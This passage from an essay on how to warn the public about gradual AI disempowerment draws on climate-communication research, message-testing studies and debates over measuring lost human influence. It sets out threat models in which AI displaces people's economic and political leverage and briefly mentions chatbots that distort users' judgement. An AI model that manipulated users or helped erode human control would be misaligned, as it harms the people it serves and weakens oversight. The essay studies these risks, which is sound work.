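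Most of the framings also rely on an abstract force, but a plot needs a person. The co-author comes closest to creating a character by comparing AI to a button that pays a million dollars and warms the Earth by a fraction of a degree each time someone presses it. The comparison includes a person, a temptation and a harm that accumulates, but it lacks an ending.

The co-author calls deskilling "the WALL-E problem", after the 2008 film in which people on a spaceship have become too pampered to walk. But the ship also has a disobedient autopilot, and the captain wins by switching it off. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), about people who live underground and depend on a machine for everything, ends when the machine breaks down. Both stories begin with gradual dependence, but their endings come from a more familiar kind of disaster story.

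### A picket line outside the ministry

Sinha's device might work without such an ending. A writer could take the step in the argument by which strikes lose their force, and give a striker an old injury that recalls how things used to be:

> Marta had broken her knee on this pavement nineteen years ago, when the ministry drove a van through the picket line because forty thousand benefit payments were stuck upstairs. The knee ached this morning, but no van came. By ten o'clock every payment had gone out, correct to the penny. A man from the minister's office brought down a tray of tea and asked whether anyone wanted a chair. Marta said they would stay until the minister agreed to talk. He nodded pleasantly and asked how many of them took sugar.

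Unlike Animal's spine, the knee shows the power that the strikers used to have, since nobody bothers to break a strike that does no damage. In the scene, no machine misbehaves and the public service works better than before. Both are features of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis that warnings about AI often leave out.

However, it loses most of the causal argument. The scene doesn't explain why the ministry automated its work, so readers will probably assume the goal was to save money or defeat the union. It shows only one organisation, so readers can't see the competition that Kulveit and colleagues stress. It also leaves out the shift from taxing wages to taxing AI profits, which gives the minister a lasting reason to ignore people like Marta.

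Readers might also expect Marta to go to court, call a newspaper or vote the government out, since nothing in the scene suggests that those remedies have weakened too. The comparison between the two strikes doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the union might have lost most of its members in nineteen years for other reasons.

A 300-page novel could restore some of this. One chapter might follow an office that refuses to automate and has to close, and another might follow a newspaper that no longer depends on readers. But every event would still be invented. Schneider-Mayerson cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. Readers who can easily imagine Marta's strike would therefore judge it more likely, whether or not the forecast behind it is sound. An honest afterword would say that her strike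 is a guess about the future, and that Hollywood studios still needed their screenwriters when the writers went on strike in 2023.

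## From concern to action

A reader may finish a novel about Marta's strike convinced that it could happen and still do nothing about it. Most of the climate studies so far, including the lake-chart experiments by Liu and colleagues, measured what people noticed, believed or felt, not what they did.

The usual explanation for inaction on climate change is psychological distance, or how remote a harm feels in time, place, social group or certainty. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) gives the example of polar bear pictures, which make climate change seem to happen far away, to animals most of us have never encountered. The apparent remedy is to show readers a flooded street in their own town. Reynolds (2024) notes that campaigners often use messages designed to make climate change feel closer.

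This advice assumes that people see climate change as distant and would do more if it felt closer. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the research and finds little support for either assumption. In opinion polls, most people say climate change is happening now and close by. People who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and reducing the distance does not reliably increase action.

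If distance were the main obstacle, making the harm seem closer should have worked more often than it did. The polls don't entirely rule out the old view, though, since a person can agree that climate change has arrived and still expect strangers to suffer the worst of it.

Van Valkengoed also told Grist that the myth that the public sees climate change as distant could help explain why people underestimate how much others care. People who think they are alone in worrying have less reason to organise, and politicians who think few voters care have less reason to pass laws.

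AI is already close to the many people who talk to a chatbot every day. The loss of influence may still feel distant, and a message that AI has come to the reader's town would do little to make it feel closer.

### What nearness changes

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory offers a reason why making a harm seem closer might not produce more action. People directly experience only what is here, now, certain and happening to them. They have to imagine everything else, and the further away it is, the more abstractly they picture it. They judge near things mostly by concrete details and immediate feelings, and distant things mostly by general beliefs and values. On this theory, making a harm seem closer changes what people base their decisions on, but may not change the average decision.

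*"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) found only four earlier experiments on whether nearness makes people more willing to act on climate change, and none gave clear support. In one, British participants saw maps and photographs of flooding in either the UK or continental Europe, and attitudes to cutting emissions did not differ between the two groups. In the study with the most favourable result, a poster about local effects increased engagement compared with no poster, while a poster about distant effects did not, but the researchers never compared the two posters directly. Some of the local posters showed forest fires or beetle infestations instead of rising seas, so the subject may have mattered more than the place.

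Brügger and colleagues then gave 80 psychology students at a British university a text about climate change that referred either to the UK or to the whole world. On a five-point scale, support for policies to cut emissions averaged 3.58 after the UK text and 3.54 after the world text. Intentions to cut one's own emissions averaged 3.43 in both groups.

The two groups seemed to reach their judgements differently, though. Among students who read about the UK, those who felt more afraid rated the risks higher, and scepticism about climate change made no significant difference. Among those who read about the world, sceptics rated the risks lower, and fear made no significant difference. The UK text was associated with more support for emissions policies only among the more fearful students. A local message may therefore increase support for such policies only in an audience that is already frightened.

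This result is suggestive, but the study was small and had several weaknesses. The researchers asked the UK group about local risks and the other group about global risks, so the two groups were rating different things. In a second experiment, Brügger and colleagues tried to induce fear by showing one group a video with dramatic music and cow carcasses and the other a video with neutral music and live sheep. The expected pattern appeared only for the fear that people reported, not for the fear that the videos induced, and people who report more fear may differ from others in many ways.

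Repeatedly mentioning the reader's home may not even make climate change feel less distant. A pilot for the second experiment used a new pair of texts that named either the UK or the wider world more than 20 times, and students who read about the UK did not say that climate change felt any closer.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran an "intervention tournament", which tests many methods at once on the same outcomes. They asked other researchers for proposals, received 36 and narrowed them to 11 short interventions. They then randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of these or to a control group that read a passage of literature.

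Afterwards, all participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies. They also said whether they would share on social media a fact about how much eating less meat and dairy could reduce emissions from food. Finally, they did a deliberately tedious task, searching through numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid to plant a real tree.

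| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share | "Doom and gloom" messages about the consequences | +12.1% |
| Tree-planting pages completed | None | No increase |

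The alarming messages increased willingness to share far more than any intervention changed belief or policy support. But the people who read them planted fewer trees than the control group. Among people who initially doubted climate change, the messages also reduced support for climate policy. A campaigner who judges messages by how often people share them would choose the alarming ones and miss both drawbacks.

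Making climate change feel closer and writing to a future child also reduced tree planting. One explanation is fatigue, since the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people answering an online survey have limited time. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, some of the reductions remained, while five other interventions seemed to increase tree planting. This adjustment was exploratory and could mislead, since people who read slowly may also be more patient with tedious tasks.

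The task also left little room for improvement, because 53 per cent of the control group completed all eight pages. So the tournament is better evidence that alarm does not increase effort than that alarm reduces it.

In every group, people who were willing to share the message also planted more trees on average, so the results don't suggest that people share instead of acting. Sharing can also be useful in itself if it starts conversations that people would otherwise avoid, though the researchers recorded only whether people said they would share.

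In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the effects on the American participants. The academics were better at predicting changes in belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. Similarly, people with long experience of AI policy may be no better than the public at predicting which warnings will make people act.

Another climate tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although major environmental organisations promote carbon footprint calculators. It also identified strategies that worked better, so some messages may still move people to act despite the failure to increase tree planting in the 63 countries.

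### The belief that acting will help

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that some interventions may have made climate change look so large that planting a few trees seemed futile. Psychologists use the term "efficacy" for the belief that one can make a difference. EP Groningen, a group of environmental psychologists, divides it into two questions. For a vegan diet, these are whether a person can keep to it and whether doing so would help reduce climate change.

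Frightening people can backfire when they doubt that they can do anything useful. Brügger and colleagues cite research on health warnings in which such people protected themselves by denying the threat. This is consistent with the fall in tree planting, but the tournament did not test whether participants had come to see their efforts as futile. In the pilot for Brügger's videos, the frightening version did not reduce people's confidence in their own ability to act or in the available remedies.

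Increasing efficacy enough to change what people do is also hard. One of the 11 interventions in the tournament, on the effectiveness of collective action, strengthened belief in climate change and support for climate policies but did not increase tree planting. Another corrected people's tendency to underestimate how much others care, the misperception that worries van Valkengoed. It had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share, and it seemed to increase tree planting only after the adjustment for time. However, planting trees alone at a computer is a poor test of either idea, since both concern what people do together.

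Maintaining readers' sense of efficacy is especially difficult when communicating gradual disempowerment because, under the hypothesis, strikes, votes and boycotts will lose their force. A reader who accepts this has a new reason to worry but less reason to strike, vote or boycott. A warning about emissions may also leave people feeling helpless, but it doesn't imply that these actions will become less effective.

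The solution is to be clear about timing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future loss, and the Robodebt case and the screenwriters' strike show that people can still win. A communicator can truthfully say that action may work now and could work less well later.

A benefit claimant might read that AI systems already make 60 per cent of her ministry's decisions, and that soon nobody there will need to listen to her. She can only feel bad about it. If the article also linked to a form for sending parliament comments by 30 June on a proposed rule that an official must read every refusal before it goes out, she could do something about it in 20 minutes. She may still doubt that her comment will count among thousands, and the writer shouldn't promise that it will unless earlier comments have changed a rule.

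### Headlines about AI

Research on warnings about AI has mostly compared different dangers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none.

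The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. This difference did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

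If this applies to gradual disempowerment, warning about it is unlikely to make readers care less about biased software. But gradual disempowerment doesn't fit neatly into either of the study's categories, because it combines everyday steps, such as replacing clerks, with a permanent loss for humanity. The study also asked how likely harms were in the next ten years, which would lead people to rate any slower harm as less likely.

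Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, which comes closer to action. However, their article focuses on how people rated the risks, and its main text reports no result for the petition.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues asked more directly about action. In October 2025, they showed messages about AI to 1,063 Americans and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

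They scored the messages using maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages drawn at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person therefore saw each of the 18 messages about three times. A message scores around zero if people pick it as the most compelling about as often as they pick it as the least compelling.

The jobs theme scored highest on average. Children also scored well, and its three messages performed similarly. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. One message lowered the average for mental health: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it placed fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

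This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. A forced choice always produces a winning message, even if nobody would sign anything after reading it. Respondents are also predicting their own behavior, and the tree-planting results show how much people's effort can differ from what they say.

The paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they state openly that they aim to mobilise the public. Before presenting their test, they argue at length that messages about extinction don't work. An independent group should repeat the test, though they describe their method clearly and none of this makes their ranking wrong.

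None of the six themes was a gradual loss of influence. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from the low score for existential risk that "diffuse or long-term threats" do not hold attention well, which could also apply to gradual disempowerment. But messages about extinction differ from messages about jobs in many other ways that could explain the score. They involve death, remind people of films, and seem far-fetched to many people.

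The paper gives three psychological reasons why people resist messages about extinction, which apply unevenly to gradual disempowerment. People avoid reminders of their own death, but disempowerment need not kill anyone. People underestimate exponential growth, which matters less for a process that could take decades. They also engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. This is a problem for examples such as losing leverage over the state, which few people have imagined, but less so for examples such as struggling to reach a human being by phone, which many have experienced. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for any of these mechanisms in the case of AI.

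One finding from the focus groups is more encouraging. Participants in the Tech-Positive Urbanites group, who use AI a lot and worry about their jobs, saw AI as part of a wider loss of control. A message about influence might give them words for something they already feel.

### Where concern about jobs might lead

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will also help protect against larger ones. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one cause. In their view, public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and transparency rules, which would also help protect against catastrophes. They call this pathway contingent because a campaign could also stop at age limits for chatbots.

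Jobs look like a better starting point for communicating about gradual disempowerment than about extinction, because replacing workers is the first step in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the remedies are poorly suited to gradual disempowerment. Safety tests check for malfunctions, and the ministry's systems could pass every test. Transparency rules would help if they required the ministry to publish how many of its decisions people still make.

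A campaign about jobs could even win something that makes disempowerment worse. If displaced workers won a guaranteed income, most of them would reasonably call that a victory, even if it left them dependent on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A campaigner who cares about workers' influence would have to ask for more, such as a say in how the income is set, and nobody has tested whether workers would find that demand as compelling as the money. People's demands may depend little on how worried they are, as in the Engagious focus groups.

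### An experiment on pace

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues compare a gradual loss of influence with a sudden one. A fair experiment would vary only the pace of the loss. A robot uprising could not serve as the sudden version, because it would also add deaths and a villain.

Both texts could instead end in 2045 with the same government, which pays every claimant on time, is funded by taxes from AI companies and no longer changes course when people strike. In the gradual text, this change takes twenty years, while in the sudden text little changes until ministers hand everything over in a single month. Half the readers of each text would also get a paragraph about a real public consultation on automated decisions, with a link and an example of a comment that changed an earlier rule. A control group would read something unrelated. All the texts should take about the same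 time to read, to rule out fatigue, which might explain the results of the climate tournament.

The researchers should first ask people to describe in their own words what, if anything, went wrong in the text, without using the word "harm", which would suggest an answer. They could then measure, in random order, policy support, willingness to share, and whether people take an action that requires effort. For the last measure, they would invite everyone to write at least 100 words to the consultation and count the comments sent. Because the effects of the climate short stories were no longer detectable after a month, the researchers should repeat some of the questions at that interval.

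Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 10 per cent of people who read the sudden text send a comment, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rate of 13 per cent among those who read the gradual one. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed for each text is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,770

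Testing whether the consultation paragraph has a larger effect with one text than with the other would require many more people. If it added 3 points with the gradual text and none with the sudden one, the researchers would need about 3,300 people in each of the four groups, or more than 13,000 before adding a control group. Hoes and Gilardi recruited somewhat fewer for their three experiments combined, so a study of this size would be expensive but feasible.

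Communicators could use the results to decide which problem to work on. If readers of the gradual text see nothing wrong with the government of 2045, they have not recognised the harm, and better charts and stories might help. If they object to it but send no more comments than the control group, recognition isn't enough. If only those who read about the consultation send more, a warning should come with a specific step to take. The experiment couldn't show what happens when people hear the same warning for ten years, during which they might get used to the warning as well as to the AI.

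## Where the comparison with climate breaks down

People who warn about climate change can point to a temperature record that grows every year. Weather stations, ships and buoys take readings around the world, and several research groups that combine them independently get closely matching results. Gradual disempowerment has no such record, because nobody has agreed what to measure. The two subjects also differ in how much has already happened, who benefits, how far politics has divided the public, and how fast things change. Each difference affects which climate communication methods people warning about disempowerment can borrow.

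### No thermometer for influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and the state. They would track AI's share of national output, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how much widely consumed content people still create, and whether democratic mechanisms still change what governments do. The last comes closest to showing how much influence people have, but it is also the hardest to measure. The others mainly show how much people use AI, and people can use AI without being disempowered. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* therefore suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector.

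Some researchers have tried to define a single number for human agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores it from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but only as shorthand, and does not specify how influence is distributed among people. A country where one minister directed every AI system and nobody else had a say could therefore score high or low.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a more exact definition for one person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified form, it is

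disempowerment = value attainable alone − value expected with the AI adviser

Both values depend on the person's original goals. If she could have achieved 60 per cent of them alone and now expects to achieve 45 per cent, the index is 15 points. A good adviser would make the index negative. The definition doesn't cover an adviser who changes what she wants, which is much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for culture. The definition would also be hard to apply to a real person, because nobody knows what she would have achieved without AI. Event attribution has the same problem with the ministry.

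In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a compound measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. Such an index could show companies gaining power over their users, but it would be less useful if people in every group were losing influence together.

Political scientists have more experience measuring things that have no physical unit. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts helped rate over 600 attributes of democracy for the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*. The dataset covers 202 countries and territories and goes back to 1789. A similar panel could rate how often a government changes course after a strike. But experts' standards can shift too. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that the recent global decline in democracy found in expert ratings barely appears in objective indicators, such as how often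 incumbents lose elections.

Until researchers agree on a measure of AI disempowerment, campaigners and companies can each choose the figure that best supports their case. Researchers don't yet agree on the concept either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the debate about losing control to AI "both diverse and divided".

### Forecasts and observations

Scientists have observed global warming and established that people are causing it. Gradual disempowerment is largely a forecast, and much of the evidence about its likelihood is expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which panel members give estimates, see how the others answered and can then revise their own. One comment from the study puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent under business as usual and 5 per cent with pragmatic countermeasures,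 citing gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values. Nobody can check such estimates, however thoughtful, against a record of past outcomes, the way meteorologists check rain forecasts.

A standard climate message is that nearly all climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. Communicators can't make an equivalent claim about AI disempowerment, because prominent AI researchers disagree about much more basic questions. Jedlička notes that the views of Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic.

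The evidence that part of the loss has already happened is weaker than some writers claim. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls cultural disempowerment "not a speculative future", on the grounds that recommendation algorithms have already proved able to radicalise political debate, shift election results and erode trust in institutions. But during the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months, and found no significant effect on political polarisation. The experiment couldn't rule out slower effects on a whole society, but those effects haven't been established.

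### When the people at risk are also the customers

Most victims of slow violence gain little from its cause. The Ogoni, for example, saw almost none of the money from the oil that polluted their land. By contrast, many of the people AI might disempower appreciate what it does for them. A claimant gets her money the same day, and a programmer goes home early. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement.

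A driver in a rich country benefits from petrol and also suffers from warming, though people who have never owned a car may suffer more. Climate campaigners therefore have some experience of asking people to give up something they like. But they can usually tell drivers that their convenience harms other people, whereas anyone warning about AI disempowerment is telling users that they are harming themselves, which many will find insulting.

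People who hand decisions to AI may also be right to do so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the assumption that this is bad. It argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so if AI systems reliably shared people's goals, refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake". This is a serious objection to any warning that counts every automated decision as a loss.

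It doesn't settle what happens if the systems, or the government that runs them, later stop serving people. Someone who gives her affairs to a good solicitor has lost little control as long as she can dismiss him. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence with no realistic way to get it back. A communicator could therefore praise the same-day payment and also ask who could still switch the system off, or change its rules, if claimants wanted that. This would be more honest than telling people a service they like is bad, and probably more persuasive, though nobody seems to have tested it.

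### An issue the parties had not claimed

Americans are divided over climate change along party lines. In figures the Pew Research Center published in 2023, 78 per cent of Democrats but only 23 per cent of Republicans called it a major threat to the country. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) examines why AI has not divided voters in the same way. It draws on a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and early November 2024.

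The experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read a different statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. In the fourth group, which read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three petitions, so there was plenty of public demand for a party to respond to.

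| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The statements mostly weakened people's earlier beliefs. The pessimistic statement, for example, raised concern about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties look for issues that divide voters, and so have little reason to campaign on one where messages push people towards the middle.

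The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition, but the pessimistic one, which most resembles a warning, made no significant difference to it, even though it persuaded more people that politicians should act. Only about 3 per cent of participants went on to sign a petition online. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

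The study has not been peer-reviewed, and its data are now two years old. The fictitious politician also had no real party behind him. American opinion on climate change split as party leaders took opposite sides, and an experiment without real parties can't show whether the same would happen with AI. There were signs that it could, since the statements increased polarisation among people over 65 and among those whose work was highly exposed to AI, a group that may grow.

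The more recent 2026 dial tests are mildly encouraging because conservatives and liberals supported many of the same specific measures. A campaigner who wants both sides to listen should probably talk about a claimant's right to reach an official, and avoid letting either party claim the issue first.

### Time to correct mistakes

AI changes within months, as Anthropic's figures on its own automation show. Fast change is easier to notice, but research on messages about it goes out of date sooner. A chart of lake ice that worked in one year will probably still work five years later, whereas the dial-test script from July 2026 needed a new section in August.

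Speed also matters for the most reassuring argument about gradual harm. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that people could respond to the problems as they emerge. A sudden takeover may leave no second chance, but a government that automates too much can notice, rehire people and change the law.

Even when AI takes over decisions gradually, the pace determines whether the public has time to reverse the change. Suppose a ministry can reverse course until AI systems make 60 per cent of its decisions, after which too few trained officials remain. Suppose also that the public objects when the share reaches 30 per cent, and that a new law then takes five years. If the share rises from zero by 2 points a year, people object in year 15 and the law arrives in year 20, ten years before the share reaches 60 per cent. If it rises by 10 points a year, people object in year 3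 and the law arrives in year 8, two years after the share reaches 60 per cent.

People might also object much later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice subtle losses of human control until they have already ceded authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which governments repeatedly rush to help industries that are visibly collapsing, while people's share in the economy slowly shrinks. This scenario is not evidence, but it fits what researchers have found about disasters and the news.

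Some kinds of influence are also invisible until people use them. Nobody knows whether a strike still works until somebody goes on strike.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks people would resist much sooner. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for depicting a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". He argues that both accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions have already gone on strike over AI, and many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

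Jedlička's second argument is that how people interpret AI can change how it develops. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. In the same way, people will react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it does. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which these reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development, which could happen before the technology reaches the stage that people fear. A warning about disempowerment could therefore help prevent it. If the warning succeeded, the forecast would turn out false, and critics might call it a false alarm.

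Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice gradual disempowerment and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily." Companies could lobby against limits on AI, and AI-assisted police might predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on anyone. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that did not. On this view, people may well protest, but the state can ignore them if it no longer needs them.

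The reply is strong, though it applies mainly to the later stages, when institutions no longer need people much. Kulveit and colleagues agree that intervention is still possible, and propose taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own. So they don't assume that everyone will do nothing, but they say little about who would fight for these measures.

The Luddites are a poor precedent for hoping that resistance would work, since the government sent in troops and the machines stayed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. He makes a good case that the process would not be smooth, but a weaker one that resistance would succeed.

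Both sides could learn from places that adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ. If they do, researchers could check whether strikes and protests succeed less often where automation has gone furthest. The comparison would be rough, since these places differ in many other ways, but better than having no slower adopter to compare against.

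### Whether to call it violence

The term "slow violence" gets much of its force from people who were poisoned, such as a woman in Freetown, Louisiana, who can hardly breathe. She can call what happened to her violence in a way that an office worker with a worrying forecast can't. A campaigner may want to use the term for both because a strong name could help persuade people to resist, but this could make her injury look like one more example in somebody else's argument and draw attention away from her.

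Calling gradual AI disempowerment "violence" assumes that the loss will happen, that it will injure people and that somebody is to blame, all of which the speaker has to prove. Readers who accept the word accept these claims without an argument, and others may stop reading.

People find it hard to complain about something that has no name. The phrase "sexual harassment" came into use in the mid-1970s, and before then many women left their jobs without a recognised term for the reason. Decades after the spraying of Agent Orange, investigators could still prove what it had done, and veterans could still demand compensation. Delay may be particularly dangerous with AI disempowerment, because people who wait for proof that they have lost political influence may no longer have enough of it to respond.

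This is a good argument for naming the harm early but not for calling it "violence". In 1975 the geochemist Wallace Broecker published a paper asking whether the world was on the brink of "a pronounced global warming", when northern temperatures had been falling for decades. His phrase named a forecast without accusing anyone, and it remained accurate when the warming came. "Gradual disempowerment" can also name a forecast in this way, although "disempowerment" isn't a neutral word either. "Slow violence" is easier to defend for harm that has already reached identifiable people, such as the Australians who received false debts from Robodebt. Teo's use of it for human rights falls between a forecast and harm to identifiable people, since she describes an erosion she believes has begun.

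### What exaggeration costs

In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. There was no good evidence for the date, and the glaciers were too thick to melt that fast. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010. The mistake took up one paragraph in a volume of 938 pages, but newspapers around the world reported it.

It is hard to say how much the mistake reduced trust, because two months earlier somebody had published stolen emails that critics said showed misconduct by climate scientists. In a 2013 article, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared American surveys from 2008 and the turn of 2010 and found that trust in scientists had fallen. Using models, they attributed part of the fall to the emails, and the loss was mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans still trusted scientists more than other sources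 on global warming. The second survey ended before the IPCC withdrew the glacier claim, so it measures the effect of alleged misconduct, not of an exaggerated warning.

Tornado warnings are a more direct test, because people soon learn whether the tornado came. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that when the share of false alarms in an area was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes there killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people than expected. In a later survey, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that Americans in places with more false alarms trusted the National Weather Service less. Repeated false alarms can evidently do harm, although residents hear many tornado warnings and may hear only a few about AI.

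Without a measure of influence, a false alarm about gradual disempowerment would be much harder to recognise, and a forecaster could not earn trust by being right. She could instead make smaller claims that people can check, for example that by the end of 2028 officials will read fewer than half of the ministry's benefit refusals, and publish the result either way.

Extreme caution has drawbacks too. In a 2013 article, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists had tended to underestimate how fast some changes would come, partly because they feared sounding dramatic. A forecaster who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment can say so without exaggerating, even though the number is alarming, as long as she also mentions the 90 per cent chance that it won't happen.
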